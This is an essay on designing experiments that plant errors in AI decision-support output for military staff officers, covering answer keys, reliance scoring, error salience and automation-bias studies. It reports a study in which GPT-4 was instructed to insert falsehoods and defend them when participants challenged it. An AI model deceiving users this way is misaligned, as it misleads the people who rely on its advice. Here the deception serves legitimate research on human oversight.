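# Planted errors in experiments on military AI decision support: design, scoring and distortions

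## Why experimenters plant errors in AI advice

A planted error is a wrong AI output that an experimenter inserts on purpose, with the correct answer recorded in advance. In research on military decision support (software that gives officers information, calculations or recommendations), the error might be a false unit location, a miscalculated fuel requirement or a nonexistent rule of doctrine. Participants work through a staff task with the AI output available, and the experimenter scores whether they catch the error or act on it. The method is older than language models. Researchers were already giving flight crews wrong automated cues when cockpit checklists became electronic.

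Suppose a logistics officer on the staff of a brigade, a formation of a few thousand soldiers, receives a supply estimate written by an AI tool. The estimate shows how much fuel, water and ammunition the brigade will use over the next three days, what it has on hand and where it will run short. The officer reads the estimate, changes nothing and signs it.

US Army doctrine already calls for forecasting tools in supply planning (Olsen, *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge*, 2026). *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain* (Federal News Network, 2026) describes logistics staffs trying out a prototype that flags shortfalls and recommends solutions. Other staff sections can use language models to summarise reports, draft orders and build briefings, according to *What Must a Soldier Still Know?* (Reid, 2026). During the 2026 war with Iran, a US Transportation Command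 bot summarised a day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, which had taken a team of four or five hours (Vincent, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, 2026).

The officer's signature shows that she agreed with the AI's fuel estimate, but not why. She may have recalculated the figure from the vehicle returns and got the same number, already had a similar number in mind, or skimmed the page because the last twenty estimates were fine. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that a count of accepted outputs does not separate people who relied on the AI from people whose own judgment happened to match it.

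Laboratory researchers often measure the influence of advice by asking for the participant's own answer first and showing the advice afterwards. They can then count how often people switch, or compute the "weight of advice", which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. An officer who first estimates the fuel requirement at 40,000 gallons, sees an AI figure of 60,000 and settles on 55,000 has moved 15,000 out of a possible 20,000, a weight of 0.75. This measures influence well enough, but it doesn't show whether 60,000 was right, and so whether she should have moved at all. The method also changes the job, because an officer who must first make her own estimate has little reason left to use the tool.

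### Staff work without an answer key

To judge whether the officer's reliance was sound, someone has to know which parts of the estimate were correct. The recorded correct answer is called the ground truth. In many experiments on AI advice, it is easy to establish because the AI only assigns a label, which is either right or wrong.

Staff products rarely have a single correct answer. Two competent planners can put the same supply point in different places and defend both choices. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for testing language models on military decisions, dropped pre-scripted answers as too rigid for tactical problems. Instead, it has a second language model grade each response against rubrics that draw on expert knowledge. *MA-Bench* (2026), which tests operational planning, describes how to evaluate language models for military planning as an open question.

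Waiting to see how the plan turns out doesn't help much either. A brigade of the US 101st Airborne Division used AI tools for mission analysis and drafting orders in a large training exercise in April 2026. Its commander told reporters that battalions were ready 72 hours ahead of time and that their defence held through three chemical attacks by the opposing force, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). This is encouraging about the tools' speed but is almost no evidence of their accuracy. The defence might have held even if the order contained a wrong grid reference, and a clever enemy move could have broken it even if every line of the order was correct. In real planning, the consequences can also take days or weeks to appear, and by then many other decisions have contributed to them.

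A live model also gives different text to officers who phrase a request differently, so one may face three mistakes and another none, and the experimenters don't know how many each officer faced. The error rate can shift between sessions too. In DASH 2, one of a series of US Air Force experiments on human-machine teaming, a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. An officer who accepted every recommendation would seem to have better judgement after such a fix, even though her behaviour had not changed.

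### What a planted error adds

Experimenters who plant errors score individual claims in the AI output instead of grading the whole plan. Each claim is a statement that can be checked separately, such as "the brigade holds 38,000 gallons of diesel". The experimenters make a few claims false, confirm that the rest are true, and give every participant the same document. This method doesn't show whether the plan is good, but it leaves only four possible outcomes for each claim: a participant accepts a true claim, rejects a true claim, accepts a false claim, or rejects a false claim.

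| | The officer follows the claim | The officer rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is right** | Sound reliance on the AI | Under-reliance: a false challenge |
| **The claim is wrong** | Over-reliance: the error survives | Sound reliance on her own judgment: the error is caught |

The terms over-reliance and under-reliance follow *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on how people use AI advice. A false challenge is a correct AI claim that a participant marks as wrong or changes to something wrong. The bottom row gives the two main figures in most planted-error studies. The detection rate is the share of planted errors that participants flag or correct, and the acceptance rate is the share that remain in the final decision or product.

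An invented example shows why an answer key is useful. Three officers each review an AI estimate with 40 claims, four of them false. The first accepts everything and so agrees with the AI 100 per cent of the time. The second strikes out only the four false claims, so her agreement is 90 per cent. The third strikes out four true claims and keeps all the false ones, so his agreement is also 90 per cent. Without an answer key, a researcher would score the second and third officers as equals, even though the second made no mistakes and the third made eight.

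Experiments also need to measure how officers respond to correct advice. An officer who rejects everything the AI recommends catches every planted error but also rejects all the good advice, and rejecting good advice can kill people. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian. An experiment that scored only missed errors would not count rejecting such a correct identification as a mistake.

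### Names for the failures

People make a commission error when they follow wrong advice from an automated aid, and an omission error when they fail to act because the aid gave no alert or left something out. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the US Army's Patriot missile system as their case of people following incorrect directions from a machine. In the supply estimate example, an officer would make a commission error by ordering fuel based on a false consumption figure. She would make an omission error if the estimate didn't mention that the only bridge on the resupply route was closed, and she sent the convoy anyway with the engineers' report unread in her inbox. Omissions fit the four-way table awkwardly because there is no claim to follow or reject, but an experimenter can still plant one by deleting a warning that a correct estimate would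 contain.

Two further terms, automation bias and complacency, describe how people come to make these errors. Automation bias is using an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability and the task warrant. The two overlap heavily, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats them as different manifestations of the same phenomenon, with attention central to both. According to the review, complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as they often do in a military headquarters. It reports both failings in experts as well as novices, and concludes that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. A recent experiment on West Point cadets, however, gives some reason to think that military education can help.

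An officer may sign an estimate containing a false figure from the AI because she never opened the source table. She may also have opened it, seen a number that contradicted the AI and still gone with the AI, as people do in severe cases of automation bias. To tell these failings apart, the experimenter needs a record of what each officer looked at as well as what she signed.

Experiments on flight crews show that wrong automated advice can impair a whole team. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, describes NASA experiments in which some crews used electronic checklists with automated cues and others used paper. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists made the resulting mistake more often than the paper crews made its equivalent, and they talked less among themselves before deciding. The paper crews served as an unaided control,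 a group that does the same task without the automated advice. Without them, the experimenters could not tell how many of the mistakes the crews would have made anyway.

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a system because one expects it to perform, whereas reliance is what a person does with the system's advice. Ibrahim and colleagues note that trust guides the intention to rely, but that people can also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. An officer with forty minutes until the orders are due may distrust the tool and still sign its estimate, while another may trust it but check every line out of habit.

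### Planting against the alternatives

Experimenters plant errors because real ones are often too rare and too varied to test how well officers catch them. Only watching officers use a real system can show how often it errs in service and what its errors look like, and no planted error is quite as convincing as a real one. But if a model gets 1 claim in 100 wrong, independently, an estimate with 40 claims has about a 67 per cent chance of containing no error. If 30 officers each received such an estimate, about 20 would have no error to catch, and the other ten or so would each face a different mistake of a different difficulty. The problem grows as models improve. After DASH 3, the next in the Air Force series, the officer in charge said his team had observed no hallucinations, meaning invented content that a model presents as fact. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this with subtle errors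 by planning algorithms in other recent Air Force tests.

Without an answer key, researchers cannot distinguish an error that everybody missed from one that never happened. The natural errors they record are therefore disproportionately ones that somebody caught, and a detection rate calculated from them will overstate how often staff catch errors. An independent audit of every output would fix this, but the auditors would then be writing the answer key after the fact, with much more work. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that it would be wrong in any case to wait for harmful cases to accumulate in the field, and they list controlled studies with planted errors as a way to measure whether people verify fluent, persuasive output.

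Experts who grade finished plans can judge whether a plan is good, which planted errors do not measure. They can give credit to two quite different solutions, and they can notice that a plan with every number right is still a bad idea. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in DASH 3 the best machine-generated courses of action scored 97 per cent for viability and tactical validity, against 48 per cent for human ones. But because those grades only compare the machine's plans with the humans' plans, they do not show what an officer does when the machine gives her a bad plan. Even when an officer and an AI write a plan together, the final grade does not separate their contributions. A sound plan may contain a false figure that happened not to matter, and the faults in a poor plan may all be the officer's.

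Questionnaires are cheap, take ten minutes and are the direct way to learn what officers think of a tool, including whether they would choose to use it, but they are a poor guide to whether officers use it well. Raees and Papangelis conclude that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. An officer who rates a tool six out of seven may be right to do so, but we could tell only by seeing how she handles its right and wrong claims.

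Planting errors gives experimenters more control than any of the three alternatives. Every participant sees the same error at the same point in the task, and the correct answer is already known, so the experimenter can change one condition and attribute a difference in the results to it. Hay wants the Army to run experiments of this general kind at its combat training centres, varying stress, fatigue and tempo, because observation alone cannot isolate cause and effect. Existing research falls short of this. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and only seven simulated the AI, which gives an experimenter the most control over what participants see.

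The drawback of that control is that the experimenter creates the errors. If a study plants four errors in 40 claims and officers accept half of those errors, the acceptance rate is 50 per cent for those four errors. That rate does not estimate how many bad supply figures a brigade will sign next year, because that number depends on how often the real system errs and on whether its mistakes resemble the planted ones.

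## Writing the errors and the answer key

Before planting errors, experimenters write a correct version of the estimate or plan, as a careful staff officer would produce it from the packet (the reports, tables and orders that participants will receive). A language model can draft the prose, but the figures in the answer key have to come from the packet. Otherwise, any mistakes in the model's draft will end up in the answer key.

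The experimenters then split the text into claims. "B Company is in grid square 4271 with 40 vehicles" contains two, because an officer might accept the location and dispute the number. Nobody can check "It will need 24,000 litres" until the experimenters add which military unit it means and over how many days. If no document can settle whether "The northern route is better", they leave it out of the key or give it a graded score. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, points out that such choices change the denominator of the final score. If one team finds 40 claims in a supply estimate and another finds 80, the same four false claims give an error rate of 10 per cent or 5 per cent. The experimenters therefore need to decide how to split the text before anyone takes part.

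Next they change one claim and find the line in the packet that proves the change wrong. Without such a line, the error tests only whether an officer already knows the correct answer. The packet itself can also be factually wrong. Belikova and Rykov distinguish faithfulness, meaning agreement with the source supplied, from factuality, meaning agreement with the facts, and a claim can have one without the other. If the packet gives 200 litres a day for a vehicle that officers know burns 300, some of them will reject a claim that the answer key marks as true, and they will be right about the vehicle. It is safer to use a figure that no officer will dispute.

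Experts then check both versions of every claim. Each expert gets the packet and one version of each claim, without knowing which claims are false, and has to confirm or refute each one and cite the page that settles it. True claims need this check as much as false ones, because if the key wrongly marks a claim as true, a participant who correctly challenges it is scored as making a false challenge. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) checked the valid entries in its set of 2,526 bibliographic references, which is used to test software that looks for fabricated citations. It kept a reference as valid only if its title appeared in at least two databases, its authors and venue were consistent, and its digital identifier, if it had one, resolved.

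The last step is a pilot with people who won't be in the main experiment. Some do the task exactly as participants will, which shows whether they have time to finish and whether any error is so absurd that they realize it was planted. Others are told that there are errors and can search for as long as they like. If nobody in the second group can find an error, the packet doesn't contain adequate proof of it, even if the experts thought it did. If several of them reject the same true claim, its wording is probably ambiguous.

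### Three errors in a supply packet

Suppose the packet contains a situation report, timed 0600 on 12 May, that puts B Company in grid square 4271, which covers one square kilometre. The AI estimate puts the company in 4571, three kilometres to the east, where a report from 10 May placed it. The newer report proves the estimate wrong, provided that no later message mentions a move and that the estimate gives the company's location as of 12 May. Without that date, an officer could fairly read 4571 as an earlier position.

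The officer can check the location in perhaps two minutes by finding both reports, seeing which is newer and comparing four digits. If she misses the error, the fuel convoy drives to an empty field while B Company waits three kilometres away, nearly out of fuel. The consequences are worse if the artillery staff copy the location, because they will then treat 4271 as clear of friendly troops.

The same estimate puts B Company's fuel use over three days at 8,000 litres, for 40 vehicles each using 200 litres a day. The correct figure is 40 × 200 × 3 = 24,000 litres. The error is believable because 8,000 litres is one day's consumption. Proving it wrong takes one multiplication, about 15 seconds' work if the three numbers are next to the total, but it might take five minutes if the officer has to count vehicles in one document and look up the daily rate in another. If a convoy brings only 8,000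 litres, the company will be 16,000 litres short, and with no other fuel its vehicles will stop after the first day.

The claim containing this error must be about consumption, not delivery, because a delivery of 8,000 litres would be right for a company that already held 16,000. The key also needs a range of acceptable corrections. An officer who writes 26,400 has added a sensible 10 per cent reserve, whereas one who writes 20,000 has noticed that something is wrong but still leaves the company short.

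If participants mark errors by highlighting text, one may highlight "8,000" and another the whole sentence. The answer key should count both as catching the same error. Belikova and Rykov looked at 6,280 pairs of differing marks that annotators had made on the same texts, and in 22 per cent of the pairs one mark lay inside the other.

The third error is an invented rule that a convoy may skip route reconnaissance if another unit has used the road in the past 48 hours. The estimate cites paragraph 4-87 of a logistics manual, but the manual's fourth chapter ends at 4-62. The packet has to include at least the whole chapter, because an extract can't show that a paragraph doesn't exist. The check takes about a minute with a searchable file. An officer who accepts the rule sends the convoy down an uninspected road where, in the scenario, rain has washed out a bridge.

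The advice makes two claims, that the rule is sound and that the cited paragraph contains it. If the manual contained the same rule at 4-31, the citation would be wrong but the advice sound, and an officer who knew the rule might reasonably leave it uncorrected. The experts therefore have to confirm that nothing in the manual supports the rule, which takes them much longer than the participant's one-minute check. Kim and colleagues met the same ambiguity with academic references. When they changed whether a real work with wrong details counted as a hallucination, a different piece of software ranked first.

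Kim and colleagues also rank fabricated references by the effort a person needs to expose them, and the ranking works well for planted errors in a military estimate. An identifier that leads nowhere, like paragraph 4-87, takes one lookup. A real identifier attached to the wrong work takes a comparison, as it would if the estimate cited a real paragraph about tyre pressure. Realistic but entirely invented references are the hardest to expose. The military counterpart is a rule with no paragraph number, which an officer could refute only by searching the manual. The experimenter can use these differences to adjust how obvious an error is.

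The three examples match kinds of error that language models make without being told to. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) lists factual errors such as wrong locations, logical errors in which a reasoning step fails, and referential errors in which the source is invented. Putting all three in one packet could also fill a gap in the research. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people handle AI advice and found none that varied the kind of content, so we still don't know whether people check numbers more carefully than citations. To find out, the experimenters would have to choose errors that take about equally long to check. Otherwise officers might catch more fuel errors than invented rules simply because multiplication is quicker.

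### Counting knock-on effects

The false location also affects the route and arrival time in the estimate. If B Company is in 4271, its true location, the convoy should take the western road and arrive at 15:10. If it is in 4571, the false location, the convoy should take the eastern road and arrive at 14:30. If an experimenter changes only the location, the estimate has the convoy going west to a company in the east, and a careful reader could spot the contradiction without opening the packet. Changing the route and arrival time as well keeps the estimate coherent and makes it closer to what a model would write if it had started from the wrong location.

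This leaves three false claims but only one planted error, and the scores depend on which is counted. Suppose a 40-claim estimate has four planted errors, one of which is the location with its two consequences. Six claims are then false, so the error rate is 15 per cent. An officer who corrects everything except the location, the route and the timetable has accepted one of the four planted errors, or 25 per cent. Counting false claims instead would raise her acceptance rate to three out of six, or 50 per cent, although she made only one mistake.

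It makes sense to calculate the detection and acceptance rates from the four planted errors, list the consequences under the error that caused them, and record separately whether each officer repaired those consequences. An officer who corrects the grid square but forgets the timetable has caught the error and still given the company the wrong arrival time. Another may first notice that the timings don't fit the distance and work back to the location, and she deserves the same credit as one who began with the situation report.

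### Advice that is poor without being false

Many of the mistakes that matter in planning are poor choices rather than false statements. In the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, some AI-generated courses of action (proposed ways to carry out a mission) were not viable. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of infrared-guided weapons in weather that didn't suit them. To plant an error of this kind, the experimenter needs a scale for measuring how much worse one option is than another.

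In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) built such a scale for a non-military target-selection task. Thirty-two participants wore augmented-reality headsets in a two-floor building and had 20 seconds to pick which of four coffee machines would get them a coffee soonest. The researchers calculated the time for each machine as the walking time at one metre per second plus 15 seconds for every person in the queue. A machine 40 metres away with one person waiting takes 40 + 15 = 55 seconds, and one 20 metres away with three people waiting takes 20 + 45 = 65 seconds, so the nearer machine is the poorer choice even though the display shows nothing false about it.

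Every set of four had one optimal machine, two suboptimal ones and one worst, with gaps of at least 10 seconds, and choices scored 1, 0.5 or 0 respectively. A simulated AI recommended a machine in each of eight trials: the optimal one five times, a suboptimal one twice and the worst once. Participants who saw the machines through the walls in an "X-ray" view accepted an average of 1.41 of the three poor suggestions, compared with 0.72 when they used a flat map. Choosing at random would have given 0.75. The graded design therefore detected a difference between the two displays without any false statements in the advice.

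Liu, Jia and colleagues describe their AI as 75 per cent accurate, because (5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 8 = 0.75. But three of the eight suggestions were not the best available, so the error rate was 37.5 per cent, and the AI's accuracy is not comparable with that of an AI that gives a wrong label 25 per cent of the time. The scoring also gives a suboptimal machine 0.5 whether it adds 10 seconds or 40. Reporting the seconds lost would avoid both problems.

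Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, made advice worse in two other ways. More than 400 online participants played a game in which they drilled for oil on a 32-by-32 grid, with a computer recommending where to drill. The researchers shifted good recommendations by random amounts, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 or 4.5 cells. Less accurate versions of the system used the larger shift more often. In some conditions, the system also ignored the environmental cost of drilling in forest, and participants were told that it did.

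Random shifts are easy to measure, but they don't look much like the Air Force's mistakes, which came from leaving something out. A system that ignores a relevant factor is closer to those mistakes. For a convoy, the experimenter could state in the commander's guidance that each minute under enemy observation adds two minutes to a route's effective time. A 90-minute route with 10 minutes exposed then counts as 110 minutes, and an 80-minute route with 25 exposed counts as 130. An AI that ignores exposure recommends the second route because it is faster, and the answer key records a loss of 20 minutes. Real commanders seldom give such an exact weighting. Without one, two experts can reasonably rank the routes differently, and then the experiment has no ground truth.

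### Scripts, edited outputs and live models

The simplest way to present planted errors to participants is a fixed script written without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters had written all the suggestions, and 12 of the 40 in the main set were wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent when the suggestion was wrong. A script gives every participant identical advice and the experimenter full control over it. This works well when the advice is a category or a number, but a long staff estimate that a person has written to sound like a language model may not sound like one.

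Editing a real model's output avoids this problem. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group got error-free advice, and the other got advice to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, only some of the cases would contain errors. The physicians given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. However, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the flawed-advice group presumably never saw an error. Optional advice is realistic, but experimenters need to log who opened it.

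Real users argue with an AI, but neither method lets the officer do so. The third option is to instruct a live model to insert misinformation. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 77 participants from two universities. Each worked with GPT-4, an old model by 2026, on three kinds of task with 15-minute limits. The participants' instructions required them to use the model and warned that they might lose pay if they didn't take the work seriously.

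In the first task, participants ranked 15 items by their value for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with the model and once without. The researchers had altered an expert ranking and told the model to defend the false version, which placed matches third for the moon instead of last. In the second task, participants summarised a 700-word article about sneezing. The researchers put 11 altered details in the model's instructions and told it to stand by them even if challenged. The third task concerned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had the model write accurate recommendations and then falsify them, and they selected 20 falsehoods that participants could check online.

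Participants ranked the survival items significantly worse with the model than without it. The researchers also recorded clicks, scrolling and typing to look for patterns associated with overreliance. In the trip task, heavy reliers copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while light reliers did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. Light reliers also tended to read the task before turning to the model. Some participants raised doubts (one prompt was "But there is no air on the moon?") but then adopted the model's answer anyway. A fixed document could not have shown this, because an officer can't raise a correct objection with it and be persuaded by its reply to drop the objection.

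The survival task would fail the packet check, though. Participants had no source to consult, and the expert ranking is far from obvious. In a pilot with 54 people, the average participant put a cosmetic mirror about 13th out of 15 for the desert, while the experts had put it first. The researchers dropped the mirror and five other items from the scoring to make the two scenarios equally hard. Even so, the task measures how far a model can push people from their own opinions, not whether they verify its claims.

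The other two tasks have a problem with the denominator. Liu, Zhou and colleagues divided the number of false details in each participant's answer by the number they had planted, 11 or 20. But the Copenhagen model produced a falsehood only when somebody asked about the relevant topic. A participant who asked about six of those topics and included all six falsehoods in her answer would score 6 out of 20, or 30 per cent, despite having believed everything she read. Similarly, someone who left the altered detail about sneezing out of a short summary would seem to have resisted it. For a live model, the denominator should be the number of errors each participant saw, which the experimenters can count from the transcripts.

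An edited output seems the best choice for most staff experiments, because officers receive a realistic document and all face the same errors. A live model is worth the extra trouble when the experiment studies what happens after an officer challenges the output.

### Removing the model's own mistakes

An edited output still contains any errors the model made itself, so reviewers must check every claim in the draft against the packet before anyone plants an error. Two reviewers who each catch 90 per cent of the mistakes would together miss only 1 per cent if their misses were unrelated. In practice they will miss more, because logistics officers are likely to miss the same mistakes. The reviewers also need to reread the draft after the errors are planted, since changing a fuel figure can make a total or percentage elsewhere false.

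Some unplanted errors will get through, and participants may find them. When an officer rejects a claim that the key lists as true, the experts should look at her reason before scoring the rejection as a false challenge. If she is right, the fairest remedy is to drop that claim for every participant, since they all read the same text. Researchers can also use the detection rate for planted errors to estimate roughly how many unplanted ones everybody missed.

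With a live model, none of this can happen in advance. Each of 77 participants has a different conversation, and the model may add falsehoods that nobody planted, such as an invented museum. The experimenters have to save every transcript and check it afterwards. Liu, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to find the planted falsehoods in participants' itineraries. This saved labour, but they call it a logical paradox to have a model that hallucinates judge whether an answer is correct. A model can search for 20 known falsehoods fairly safely, though people should check a sample of its results, but it is unreliable for judging errors that aren't on the list.

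### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Even carefully planted errors are artificial, so a sceptic could say that catching them shows little about catching real ones. People who build tests for error-detecting software have argued about this for years. The case for planting is mostly practical. Natural errors are rare, and *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces one such test, adds that they are costly to label. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) defends synthetic errors modelled on real ones, arguing that some are tricky enough to mimic natural errors, but concedes that natural errors are more valuable.

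The evidence on the other side is stronger. *HalOmi* (2023), a study of machine translation, compared how well detection methods worked on natural mistranslations and on ones from a deliberately disturbed model. It found that conclusions from the disturbed model were unlikely to carry over to natural errors. Belikova and Rykov likewise warn that success on synthetic errors doesn't necessarily transfer. These results concern software, which can rely on quirks of the editing process that a human reader would never notice. They are still a good reason not to assume that officers treat planted errors the same way as natural ones, though they don't prove a difference.

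*HALLMARK* reports that most fabricated references from real papers had several things wrong at once, while this was rare among those that Kim and colleagues made by altering a valid reference. Natural and planted errors in military advice may differ in the same way. A model that invents a doctrinal rule probably also invents the paragraph number, heading and wording, so an officer has several chances to notice. An experimenter who changes "24 hours" to "48 hours" in a real rule gives her only one. Planted errors of this sort could therefore be harder to catch than natural ones, which would make officers look worse than they are. An edit that clashes with the sentence after it can have the opposite effect, because the clash makes the error easier to notice.

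The mix of errors may matter even more. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that ran DASH 2, described plans that failed to allow for the weather. The DASH 3 team observed no hallucinations, according to Breaking Defense. If planning tools now mainly make errors of omission, an experiment full of false grid squares and invented paragraphs measures how well officers catch mistakes they may seldom meet. Liu, Zhou and colleagues took care over the fluency and style of their misinformation, and pilot participants found it natural enough, but the researchers acknowledge that planted falsehoods don't fully reproduce the randomness of real hallucinations.

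The objection is sound when someone uses a detection rate from planted errors to predict performance in the field. It is weaker when an experimenter compares two groups of officers who face the same errors, for example one with a checklist and one without. Even then, the checklist might help officers catch false numbers but not a failure to consider the weather.

Experimenters can also narrow the gap by collecting errors instead of writing them. Belikova and Rykov describe "semi-natural" tests, in which researchers create conditions that make a model fail and keep the resulting mistakes. A military team could remove the 12 May situation report, ask the model for a supply estimate and see how it handles the older location. They would then put the report back in the packet, correct any other errors and give every officer the same document. The model would have produced both the error and its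 effects on the route and timetable, and the answer key would still be complete. Because these errors come disproportionately from the missing report, they can't show how often the model errs in normal use. To test errors they have written themselves, the team could mix 20 of them with 20 collected this way and ask experienced officers to sort the two kinds. If the officers do much better than chance, the written errors need more work.

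## Setting how obvious the errors are

Experimenters can adjust a planted error's salience, which is how readily it stands out to a competent person who reads the output and has the source material. Salience depends on how large the error is, how much it conflicts with common knowledge, how close the contradicting evidence is and how much effort checking takes. In the fuel example, B Company needs 24,000 litres for three days and the AI estimate is 8,000. Each row of this table changes one property of that error and keeps the others the same as far as possible.

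| What varies | Harder to notice | Easier to notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Size** | The estimate gives 22,000 litres | The estimate gives 8,000 litres |
| **Common knowledge** | The 8,000 litres are for a new hybrid vehicle | The 8,000 litres are for a truck that every officer has used |
| **Closeness of the evidence** | The correct total is in an annex 30 pages away | The correct total is in a table beside the estimate |
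| **Effort of checking** | The officer has to add up 40 separate vehicle returns | The officer multiplies 40 × 200 × 3 |

The size of an error is the hardest of these to change on its own. A figure of 240,000 litres is ten times too high, but an officer can reject it without opening the packet because it implies that each vehicle burns 2,000 litres a day. A figure of 22,000 litres is only 8 per cent too low, and an officer who notices may let it pass because a normal 10 per cent reserve would cover the gap. To study size alone, the experimenters need several wrong figures that all look possible and would all matter if the convoy delivered those amounts.

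What counts as common knowledge depends on the reader. The false total works out at about 67 litres per vehicle per day. A logistics officer who has supplied that truck for years will sense that this is too low, but a cadet may not, and nobody has the experience to judge such a figure for a vehicle that entered service last month.

Closeness determines whether the officer comes across the evidence without looking for it, and effort is the work she has to do once she has it. Forty vehicle returns on the facing page are close but take a lot of work to check. A correct total in a distant annex takes seconds to compare, but she has to find it first.

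### Failure size and nearby evidence in the cockpit

Most of the evidence on error size comes from pilots monitoring autopilots. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, reviews experiments going back to the 1960s. In one, Gai and Curry (1977) had pilots fly automated landings in a simulator and introduced errors into the airspeed or glide-slope indicator (which shows whether the aircraft is on the correct descent path). The pilots detected larger errors faster, but there were only two pilots.

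In 1968, Vreuls and colleagues compared kinds of autopilot failure. When the autopilot drifted off course by a quarter of a degree per second, pilots missed 5 of 216 failures. When it stopped controlling the aircraft, they missed 39 of 216. Without a warning light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice that it had stopped, compared with 7.2 seconds for the drift. In 1997, Beringer and Harris tested 24 pilots on a wider range of failures. All of them responded to a violent roll within five seconds, but they took between 13 seconds and more than four minutes to respond to a slow drift in the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level.

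Those results probably carry over only partly to staff work. A drifting aircraft gets further off course until somebody notices, so even a small failure grows. A wrong fuel figure stays the same however long the officer looks at it, and nothing gets worse until the convoy arrives with too little fuel.

People don't always use evidence that is close at hand. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots received a false warning of an engine fire that no other instrument supported, and virtually all of them shut down the engine. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine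 running.

Sixty-seven per cent of the pilots later recalled supporting evidence that had not been there. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this phantom memory and suggests that experience can make it worse, because experienced pilots tend to see what they expect to see. Asking officers afterwards therefore won't show whether they noticed the contradicting evidence.

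Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, gives cleaner evidence on whether people catch an error when the correct information is close by. In the first study, 80 students performed a simulated flying task, half of them with a computer that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this half that the computer could be wrong but that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right. These students still followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations that conflicted with those displays. They were also steering to keep a moving target centred, which took up most of their attention.

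In three later studies, students did not have to check the gauges themselves. The experimenters wrote out what the computer and the gauges each indicated, side by side, and asked the students what they would do in a plane, a car or a nuclear power station. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average for the plane was 0.01, and the other two averages were also close to zero. Skitka concludes that people in the flying task had mostly failed to check the gauges, rather than checking them and discounting what they showed.

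This is good evidence that closeness matters, but it isn't a pure test, because the written scenarios had no competing task and gave a percentage for the reliability of each source. In the car and power station scenarios, where one source called for action and the other for none, students also leaned towards the one that called for action, an influence unrelated to salience. Officers might therefore accept a false reason to send a convoy more readily than a false reason to hold it back, even if both errors were equally easy to check.

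### Blatant errors and impossible ones

Suppose an estimate contains two planted errors and half the officers catch each one, so the detection rate is 50 per cent. If the experimenters add two errors that everybody catches, the rate rises to 75 per cent. If they add two that nobody can find, it falls to 25 per cent. The officers are equally careful in all three versions, so a detection rate means little unless the experimenters also report how hard the errors were to find.

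An error that officers cannot detect inflates the acceptance rate without measuring reliance, because an officer who searches the packet for ten minutes gets the same score as one who signs without reading it. A short time limit can have the same effect even when the error is detectable in principle. If the proof takes 20 minutes to find and officers have 15, the acceptance rate reflects the time limit rather than reliance.

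Blatant errors do more damage because they can change how officers treat the rest of the document. Officers may realize that an absurd figure was planted. Even if they don't, it can lower their opinion of the tool. In two target-detection experiments, participants used an automated aid that either made mistakes only on difficult trials or made some on easy ones, where people could readily judge the target for themselves. Those who saw the easy mistakes trusted the aid less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and performed worse overall. This happened whether the aid missed targets or raised false alarms.

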